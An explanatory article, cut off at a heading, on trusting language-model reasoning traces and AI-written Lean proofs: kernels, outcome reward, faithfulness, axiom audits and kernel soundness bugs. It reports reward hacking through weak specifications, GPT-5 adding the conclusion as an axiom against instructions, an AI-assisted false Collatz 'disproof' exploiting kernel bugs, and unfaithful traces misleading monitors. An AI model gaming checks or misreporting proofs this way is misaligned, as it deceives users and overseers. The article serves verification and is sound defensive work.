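# Can a language model's long chain of thought be trusted when a proof assistant checks the result?

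## Background: reasoning traces, formal proofs and what the checker sees

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it mechanically. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians and software engineers have used proof assistants for decades, and language models now write proofs for them too. Before writing a proof, a model usually produces a long text, mostly in ordinary prose, containing ideas, calculations, false starts and corrections. This whole text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

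The proof assistant checks the formal proof but not the trace, and it cannot determine whether the trace led to the proof. A successful check therefore gives a reader very good reason to believe the proof but, without other evidence, no reason to believe the trace.

### From the problem to the verdict

Suppose the problem, in ordinary language, is to prove that if n is even, then m × n is even for every whole number m. A proof assistant cannot use this sentence until a person or a model writes the formal statement, which is the theorem in the assistant's own language together with the definitions it uses. When a model writes the formal statement, the translation is called autoformalisation. After the formal statement is written, the model writes its trace and then a proof script.

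In Lean, with the Mathlib library loaded, the result might look like this. The theorem and proof are lightly adapted from the *Introduction* of the tutorial Mathematics in Lean. The second line is a deliberately false addition.

```
theorem even_product : ∀ m n : Nat, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  -- n is odd, so m * n is odd too.
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk, mul_add]
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement. The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. There are three here:

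- `rintro` introduces m and n and unpacks the assumption. Mathlib defines "n is even" as "there is a number k with n = k + k", so this line supplies such a k and records the equation under the name `hk`.
- `use m * k` offers m × k as the number whose double is m × n. The goal is now the equation m × n = m × k + m × k.
- `rw` rewrites the goal. It replaces n by k + k and then multiplies out with the distributive law, `mul_add`. Both sides are now identical, and Lean closes the goal.

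The line that starts with two dashes is a comment, so Lean skips it, and the file compiles even though the comment contradicts the theorem. Lean does not check a model's reasoning trace either, and the trace is usually not in the file.

The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a finished proof is acceptable, checks a proof term rather than the script. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean produces this term. A parser turns the characters of the file into syntax trees, and the elaborator then translates those trees into a much simpler core language, running the tactics as it does so. In the core language a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type. The term for the theorem above is a function that takes m, n and the evidence that n is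 even, and returns the number m × k together with a proof of the equation.

| Text | Language | Does the kernel check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Ordinary prose | No |
| Formal statement | Lean | Yes, in its elaborated form, as the type the proof must have |
| Reasoning trace | Mostly ordinary prose | No |
| Proof script | Lean tactics | No, the elaborator runs it |
| Proof term | Core language | Yes |

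The kernel checks a finished proof term, which leaves out much of how the proof was written. The *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official tutorial proves a small theorem of propositional logic with a five-line script and again with a two-line script, and both produce exactly the same term. Rocq works the same way. The *Core language* chapter of its manual describes tactics as a means of building a proof term for the kernel to verify.

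This design is meant to keep the trusted part small. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, calls tactics "untrusted code". A program of any complexity may search for a proof, and nobody needs to trust it, because it has to produce a term that the kernel can check. Likewise, nobody needs to trust a language model or know how it found a proof. But because the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on where the proof came from, it isn't evidence of the proof's origin.

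The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of the statement it proves as separate questions. The kernel checks only the first, and its result is relative to the axioms the file assumes. Kernels also occasionally have bugs, such as the one that Lean 4.32.1 fixed in July 2026.

### How models work with a proof assistant

*Seed-Prover* (ByteDance Seed AI4Math, 2025) divided existing systems into step-level provers, which write a proof line by line with feedback from Lean after each line, and whole-proof provers, which write the entire script at once. In the simplest whole-proof arrangement, the model writes a long reasoning trace and then one script, which Lean accepts or rejects. Other arrangements tie the trace and the proof together more closely.

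*Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a model to write a short passage of informal reasoning, or "thought", about the current goal before writing each tactic. Training data was hard to find because human-written Lean proofs contain the tactics but not the thinking. GPT-4 did poorly when asked for the reasoning directly, so the researchers showed it the goal and the correct tactic and had it write a thought that might have come before the tactic. They designed the prompt to stop the thoughts from sounding like hindsight. Fine-tuning on the resulting 52,438 thoughts raised the share of competition problems solved from 29.5% to 32.8%, but the thoughts are rationalisations by construction, since GPT-4 wrote each one after seeing the correct tactic.

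Lean's error messages offer another way to connect reasoning traces and formal proofs. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons at length and drafts a proof, which Lean compiles. If compilation fails, the system adds the error log to the model's context and the model writes a revised proof. The trace then contains the error log, which is reliable and not written by a model. To teach the format, Ji and colleagues collected failed proofs, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct them, and kept the corrections that Lean accepted. Some training examples combine a long trace, the failed proof and Claude's correction in a single output, so the model learned partly from traces that ended in failed proofs.

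ByteDance's system proves lemmas, small intermediate theorems, before it tackles the main theorem. ByteDance's toy example is a proof of 1 + 2 = 3 from the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Lean can check each lemma separately, and the system can store the proved ones and reuse them in later attempts. In its lightest setting, the system refines each attempt over 8 to 16 rounds, using Lean's messages and the model's summaries of its earlier work. Some rounds only repair syntax, while others change the whole line of argument. In the heaviest setting, the model proposes about 5,000 conjectures on a single problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days, it has several thousand proved facts to use.

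When a proof is built from lemmas, the kernel checks more of the reasoning, which clearly helps in judging the trace. But the informal reasoning is scattered over thousands of separate runs, so it is no longer obvious which text counts as the trace of the final proof. The trace from the last run may start from lemmas without recording how they were found.

### Outcome reward

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final proof or answer is accepted. Seed-Prover's reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, plus a penalty that pushes the model to write lemmas first. Ji and colleagues used the compilation result and a smaller reward for correct formatting. They also tried a finer reward based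 on the details of Lean's feedback, but it did not help.

Write s for the formal statement, t for the trace and p for the proof. The chance that the model produces p is a sum over all the traces it might write first:

P(p | s) = Σₜ P(t | s) · P(p | t, s)

The reward depends on s and p but not on t, so two attempts that end in the same accepted proof earn the same reward, even if one followed a careful derivation and the other a page of nonsense. Lean-STaR's later training rounds similarly keep the successful attempts with all their thoughts and train the model on them again, so a mistaken thought becomes a training example as long as the proof was accepted.

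Outcome reward can still favour correct reasoning, because correct reasoning presumably leads to an accepted proof more often than incorrect reasoning does. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) offers some evidence from logic puzzles with a known ground truth. A symbolic theorem prover checked about 89,000 assertions from a model trained with a reward for the final answer only. The assertions came from 1,768 traces that had reached the right answer, and 94.6% of them followed from the given facts. The figure was 98.2% for a model trained directly on correct proofs. The first figure is high for a property that training did not reward, but with about 50 assertions per trace, it still means an average of two to three unsupported assertions in each trace. The audit also skipped everything the model had marked as a supposition.

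Outcome reward can also go wrong when the formal task is loosely specified. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write verified programs, and the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

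### Four properties that the verdict leaves open

Four things can be wrong with a trace and a proof that the kernel has accepted.

| Property | Question | A case where it fails and the kernel still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement match | Does the formal statement say what the original problem said? | The problem is about real numbers, the formal version is about natural numbers, and no natural number satisfies its assumptions |
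| Proof match | Do the written argument and the checked proof make the same argument? | The prose argues by induction on m, while the script picks m × k and multiplies out |
| Trace validity | Do the steps in the trace follow from one another and lead to the stated result? | The trace gets a multiplication wrong, and a tactic redoes it correctly |
| Trace faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the output? | The model recalls the proof from its training data and puts a plausible derivation in front of it |

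The failure of statement match in the table is a real example. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took a correct reasoning step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 to 51. They then gave it to Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it, including the wrong answer. Lean can therefore prove the translated statement easily. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly made x a real number.

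Lin and colleagues give an example of an invalid trace. One of their model's thoughts contains a calculation error, but the proof is correct because the next tactic, `nlinarith`, does the calculation itself. They present this as an advantage of combining a language model with a proof assistant. It does help prove the theorem, but it also hides the mistake from someone who wants to learn from the thought.

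Abandoned attempts make validity harder to define. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses traces made of Lean tactics, so Lean can replay the whole trace, including dead ends. Among its reference traces for provable statements, every final proof was valid, but only 98.8% of the traces replayed without a fault, because one contained an invalid branch that was later discarded by backtracking. Few people would count a discarded branch against an argument. Anyone checking validity has to decide beforehand whether to check the whole trace or only the steps the conclusion depends on.

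In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the validity and faithfulness of a trace. A trace is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. It is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. If a model relies on a wrong step and reports it accurately, the trace is faithful but invalid. A model may also write a valid derivation that played no part in the result, in which case the trace is unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the output changes.

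Proof match, by contrast, compares the trace with the checked proof and doesn't establish how either was produced. A trace can describe the proof line for line without having produced it, as in Lean-STaR's training data.

Papers use "faithful" for several of these properties, which makes the literature harder to follow. Cornish and colleagues call a translation into Lean "faithful" when it keeps the meaning of the original step, even if that step is false. This is statement match applied to single steps of a trace. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) also uses "faithfulness" for statement match, and warns that valid proofs do not guarantee it. The "proof-faithfulness audit" in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* measures whether assertions are logically entailed, so its 94.6% is a figure for trace validity. Of these four papers, only the one by Nwadike and colleagues uses the word to mean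 that the trace reflects what the model relied on. A reader who sees a system's reasoning described as "95% faithful" therefore has to check which property was measured before drawing any conclusion.

### What a reader may want from a trace

How much these properties matter depends on why someone is reading the trace. A person who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the trace if the checker accepts the proof, the proof uses no suspicious axioms and the formal statement matches the problem. The trace may help them notice a mismatch, for instance if it refers to real numbers and the formal statement does not, but its quality does not affect whether the theorem is true.

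A student or mathematician who wants to learn from the argument needs the trace to be valid. Proof match helps because, if the prose and the checked proof make the same argument, the kernel's check also supports the prose. That support is weaker where a single tactic covers steps that the prose spells out. Faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose, since people learn from textbook proofs, which rarely record how anyone found them.

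Nwadike and colleagues point out that a correct answer can come from memory, loose association or an actual search for a solution, and that the answer alone does not show which. They regard validity as the property that most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. This seems incomplete for formal proofs. If the proof was in the training data, a valid trace beside it shows that the model can write a sound derivation, but not that it could have found the proof. Showing that requires some evidence that the trace is faithful, or a theorem whose proof the model cannot have seen.

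Finally, a developer may want to monitor the trace, for example for signs that a model is looking for a loophole in the checker. Monitoring depends mostly on the trace's faithfulness and very little on its validity. If the model relied on a bad step, the trace should show it, and a polished derivation that had no influence on the output would mislead the developer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces are often unfaithful, but argue that researchers should measure and improve their faithfulness instead of giving up on them. That is a reasonable research programme, but a developer who relies on a particular trace today still needs to test whether it is faithful.

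## Checking that the accepted proof proves the intended theorem

An accepted Lean proof supports a theorem only if the file states that theorem and the acceptance is genuine. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, divided this check into four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions apply to any repository of Lean code, but Buzzard had AI-generated code particularly in mind.

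| Buzzard's question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | Read the statement and the definitions it uses |
| Does the code compile? | Build it in a sandbox, with the right version of Lean |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | List the axioms and compare the proof with a locked copy of the statement |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Run other kernels on the same proof |

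How strict the check should be depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Whatever a model's intentions, it makes sense to check its proof as strictly as an adversary's, because an outcome reward can favour proofs that exploit loopholes.

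### Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. With the names changed, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and `def` gives this statement a name, so the code proves nothing yet. The second line covers all natural numbers x, y, z and n, and Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, start at 0. Take x = y = z = 0 and n = 3. The condition n ≥ 3 holds, but 0³ + 0³ equals 0³, so the statement is false. Ruling out three zeros would not be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is also a counterexample. The repair is to require all three numbers to be positive:

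```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n ≥ 3 →
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The false version compiles because a false statement can still be well formed. But Lean would reject any attempt to prove it, so someone would notice the mistake fairly soon. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the repaired version had said x < 0 instead of x > 0, the assumption would be impossible, as in Kimina's mistranslation, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

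Mistakes of both kinds turn up in published benchmarks. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Many of the variants contain the same problems, so these numbers are not an error rate.

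Some faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without an error message. In other cases the translation lost part of the problem, for example by keeping an inequality but dropping the request to say when equality holds. One benchmark problem assumed that a word had no period smaller than N. The formal version allowed 0 as a period, which every word trivially has, so the assumption could never hold. A program can find many such faults by searching for counterexamples or contradictory assumptions, but a person still has to check that a consistent, true statement is the intended one.

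Sometimes the formal theorem is a different result from the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Among the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard reports about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but is not the headline result. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily think the headline result had been checked.

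Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its file imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. These definitions cover the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list, most of which Mathlib does not yet define. When Buzzard wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

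Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, but a proof can rule out only some errors. The classification says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a wrong definition left one group off the list, the statement would be false and a proof should be impossible. But if a definition were loose enough to add extra groups to the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof would not reveal the error.

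Checking takes much less effort for ordinary papers. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough preparation to check that a model had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly. Taylor already knew the mathematics, which a reader of someone else's paper may not.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean file means elaborating it and passing its proofs to the kernel. This catches false steps, failed tactics and unproved goals. It usually takes little computing power, but recent AI-generated proofs are so large that they need much more. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to make any claim about the proof until it compiled, and he compiled it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic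 provided.

Compiling a proof file is also a security risk, because tactics are programs and a file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it. This is why Buzzard put the Fermat files in a sandbox before compiling them.

Whether a proof compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on an AI-written website, applies all four of Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims. Two no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, although nobody had changed them. A reader should therefore know which versions of Lean and Mathlib the author used before treating an error as a fault in the proof.

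In the usual editor, blue double check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel accepts its proof. They are enough for everyday work on one's own proofs, but not for a proof from an untrusted source. The security firm Trail of Bits got the check marks to appear beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings, and it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

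### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

A Lean file can compile without containing a finished proof. The placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof and lets people work on a long argument in pieces. Lean gives a warning and treats the missing part as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, the check marks still appear beside a theorem if the `sorry` is in a lemma the theorem depends on.

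The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom behind the theorem, including those that its lemmas use. For the example about even numbers, a reader would add `#print axioms even_product` to the end of the file. The possible entries are:

- **Standard axioms.** `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when Lean forms a quotient, as in arithmetic modulo n. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses all three, and they are no cause for concern.
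- **`sorryAx`.** The proof is unfinished somewhere.
- **`Lean.trustCompiler`.** In versions up to 4.28.0, this means that the proof used native evaluation: a compiled program did a calculation and the kernel took the result on trust. The reader then has to trust Lean's compiler as well.
- **Anything else.** Someone added an axiom, and the theorem holds only if that axiom is sound.

An added axiom is sometimes defensible. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat forum, could imagine a proof that assumes one important earlier result because it is too hard to formalise. But Rute judged that each axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", and anyone reading the proof has to check the axiom as carefully as the theorem. Checking is especially important when the model wrote the axiom, as models have done in some experiments.

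*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs in this way. The proofs were for problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 438 of them and Kimina-Prover-72B wrote 197. None contained `sorry`, and none used added axioms other than those for native evaluation. Under a stricter rule that also excluded native evaluation, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed. The eleven that failed used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code. They may well be correct, but accepting them requires trusting that code as well as the kernel.

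Yang and colleagues could not audit a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files its developers released as miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of every proof.

The statements did worse than the proofs. An automatic comparison of the formal and informal versions flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items as mismatched. The comparison measures how similar the texts are, so I would not conclude much from it about any single item.

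 The overall rate is more credible, because it comes within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that expert annotators had found.

A clean axiom report also depends on a sound version of Lean. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success for a theorem that had not passed the normal kernel check, without the usual warning about `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on this bug, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. These proofs do not necessarily contradict the clean audit, because the PutnamBench proofs were outside its scope and the miniF2F proof may not have been among the 438.

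Tactics can use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. The tool `lean4checker` exposes such theorems by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check` has done a similar job inside a sandbox, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

Replay cannot show that the statement still means what it appears to mean. Lean lets files define new notation and change how it reads existing notation, so a hostile import could give a familiar line of code a different meaning. The remedy is to compare the proof with a locked statement. Lean's *Comparator* documents a tool for this. The reader, or someone the reader trusts, writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` for its proof. The model supplies a solution file with the same theorem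 and a real proof. Comparator then:

1. builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results;
2. checks that the statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in both;
3. checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list;
4. replays the solution through the kernel.

Comparator can't detect a mistake in the challenge file. If that file contains the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, comparator will check the model's proof against the false version. Another problem arises when the challenge leaves a definition for the model to fill in. If the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true or false and then prove the answer, a model could give the conjecture itself as the "answer" and prove, trivially, that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check of every such definition, by a person if necessary.

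The tool takes some effort to set up. In December 2025, Rute found its sandbox requirements "quite onerous" because they included Linux and a programming language that nothing else in Lean needs.

### Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types.

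A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. The type is nested if its definition places it inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in the data that the type stored, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked it. An argument of the wrong type there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

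Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists all versions before 4.32.2 as vulnerable and notes that the false proof depends on no axioms, so the axiom report would not have exposed it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), comparator did not protect against this bug either. By contrast, the Lean Language Reference describes the bug fixed a week earlier in Lean 4.32.1 as harmless to anyone using comparator.

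De Moura's postmortem names no genuine theorem that depended on the bug. Ordinary Lean code could not reach it, because the elaborator rejects the badly typed argument. An exploit needed a metaprogram, a program that runs during compilation and can send definitions directly to the kernel. An honest proof is therefore unlikely to have used the bug by accident. The postmortem does not report a systematic recheck of existing proofs, but a newer kernel with a consistency proof has since checked all of Mathlib.

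The usual defence against kernel bugs is to check the proof with a second kernel written by a different programmer. The Collatz disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, by exploiting a separate bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed in a newer version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

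In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against the whole approach. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it does not start when the first one breaks down.

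De Moura answered that the exploit had needed two different bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so they are not quite the case Paulson was asking for, but they are still decent evidence that a second kernel helps if it is up to date and really independent. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design.

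Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which shows that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust. The translation, con-ron, protects against bugs in that compiler, but it follows the same algorithm as con-leche and shouldn't count as a wholly independent check.

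These checks are quick for most projects. Con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But de Moura warns that the current method does not scale to the largest developments, some of which now exceed 50 million lines. A second kernel would be most useful for these developments, because most are too long for anyone to read.

As of December 2026, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen a model exploit such a bug without being told to, and regarded the apparent cases as publicity stunts. That is reassuring about past proofs, but models have become good at finding kernel bugs, and checking a proof with a second kernel takes little effort compared with the harm of being wrong about a major theorem. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people in the Lean community used con-leche to check it.

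### What remains when every check passes

Suppose a competent reader has approved the statement and its definitions, the code compiles, and comparator and several current kernels accept the proof. Lean then guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge file and uses only the permitted axioms. This guarantee assumes that the challenge file and its imports are trustworthy, that at least one of the kernels is correct, and that the sandbox, operating system and hardware worked properly.

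Most mathematicians take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their foundation, while Lean uses type theory, so what a Lean proof establishes for them depends on how the two are related. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 work, which translates each kind of system into the other. The translation from type theory into set theory needs ZFC plus some inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

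Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, made the connection more exact. They proved that a statement in second-order arithmetic, a language for natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, has a proof in Lean's logic if and only if it has one in ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

The proof assistant's guarantee does not cover a prose argument that comes with the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not match its prose proof.

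If the checks pass, the repaired version of Fermat's Last Theorem follows from ZFC and those cardinals. A counterexample would consist of four specific numbers, and the same axioms would be enough to verify it by arithmetic. Both the theorem and its negation would then be provable, so if the axioms are consistent, no counterexample exists.

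## Checking statements and axioms that the model wrote itself

The checks so far compare a proof with a locked statement that a person has read and approved. Often no such statement exists, because the user gives the model a problem in English and the model translates it into a formal statement, chooses the axioms and proves the result.

Logic problems about everyday matters leave the most room for error. A mathematical statement can mostly use definitions from Mathlib, but Mathlib doesn't define everyday terms such as "cat" or "blue", so the model has to define every term itself and state every premise as an axiom. The code below is lightly adapted from a prompt in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* by Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut. The premises are that the cat is blue and that anyone who is blue is nice. The conclusion is that the cat is nice.

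```
axiom obj : Type
axiom Cat : obj
axiom Blue : obj → Prop
axiom Nice : obj → Prop
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

The first four lines introduce a type of things, one thing called `Cat`, and two properties. The premises are the fact `T1` and the rule `R1`. The last line proves the theorem by applying `R1` to `Cat` and `T1`.

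Suppose the model had added `axiom T2 : Nice Cat` and given `T2` as the whole proof. Lean would accept that too. The command `#print axioms` helps less than usual here, because even the correct version depends on six non-standard axioms. It shows which premises a proof used, and a proof that uses neither `T1` nor `R1` should make a reader suspicious, but someone still has to compare each axiom with the English.

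### How a translation can go wrong

Kim and colleagues sort the errors into four groups. They took the mistranslations from earlier studies in which students and language models translated single sentences. They added the other groups because the problems in their own study have several premises.

| Error | What happens | Example with the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A premise turns into a different claim | "Anyone blue is nice" becomes "anyone nice is blue" |
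| Fabrication | The model adds an axiom that the premises do not contain | "The cat is nice" appears as an axiom |
| Omission | A premise, or a condition inside one, disappears | "Anyone blue is nice" becomes "everyone is nice" |
| Contradiction | The axioms cannot all be true | "The cat is not blue" appears beside "the cat is blue" |

Many such errors only make the proof fail. For example, if the model reverses the rule about blue things, it can no longer prove that the cat is nice. Kim and colleagues use the term "formalization gaming" only for errors that let a proof compile when it would not have compiled with a correct translation. The definition depends on the error's effect, so it applies whether or not the model was trying to cheat.

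### When the model does everything in one pass

Kim and colleagues tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 problems. They took 203 from FOLIO, where the conclusion may be true, false or uncertain given the premises, and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, which has only yes-or-no answers. Each model attempted every problem three times in each condition and could use Lean's error messages to revise its code.

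In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three conditions:

- In the baseline, the model chose its own answer and could say "Uncertain".
- In the directed condition, the prompt told the model which answer to prove, and the model could report failure. Each problem ran twice, once in each direction, so at least one of the two requests was for something that did not follow.
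- The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation of the premises might not be enough. It also dropped the worked example in which a model reports failure.

The nudged condition comes close to inviting the model to distort the axioms. Between 87% and 99% of the one-pass outputs compiled, so the models could write Lean that compiles, but they mostly did not force proofs. In the baseline, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. When the prompt told GPT-5 to prove the FOLIO conclusions true, it reported failure 65.7% of the time, which is close to the correct rate, since 64.5% of those conclusions are not true. With the hint, it reported failure 61.7% of the time.

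Kim and colleagues report no evidence of systematic gaming in one-pass work. That seems right for these prompts, although the hint had some effect. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify the translations behind 124 wrong answers. It found a mismatch in 12 of the 75 cases without the hint and in 17 of the 49 with it. Most often, the translation added common-sense knowledge that the premises did not contain. Only two of the 29 mismatched translations assumed the conclusion outright.

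The other 95 wrong answers came from translations the judge considered correct. This can happen when a problem has a wrong label or contradictory premises, and FOLIO contains both. A sample of wrong answers is also little help in finding mistranslations that lead to the right answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some.

### When translation and proof are separate stages

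An obvious precaution is to finalize the translation before the proof begins. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this code and the original English, with instructions to supply the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. Comparator uses similar challenge and solution files, but here the model also wrote the challenge.

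The results were worse. Accuracy on FOLIO fell from 85–87% to 70–76%, and GPT-5 often ignored the instruction. It added axioms in 107 of its 909 second-stage runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases because the problems themselves were faulty, and had the judge classify the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
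| A claim with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| Something that contradicted the other axioms | 12 |
| A mistranslated premise | 2 |
| Nothing objectionable | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. It added them in 88 problems, and in 73 of those it did so in some runs but not others. In these 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one. The design probably encouraged this, because the second stage could not correct a poor translation and the only worked example in its prompt was a successful proof.

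DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms in only two cases. It made its errors in the first stage by mistranslating premises, and its proofs then used those premises as written.

Such errors can get past every check in the experiment. Kim and colleagues looked for wrong answers, for problems in which the model proved both directions, and for changes between the stages. A premise that was wrong from the start causes no change between stages. If it happened to lead to the right answer, only the judge could catch it, because the two-stage runs did not try both directions. The judge also missed some of these errors.

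### Two traces read beside the code

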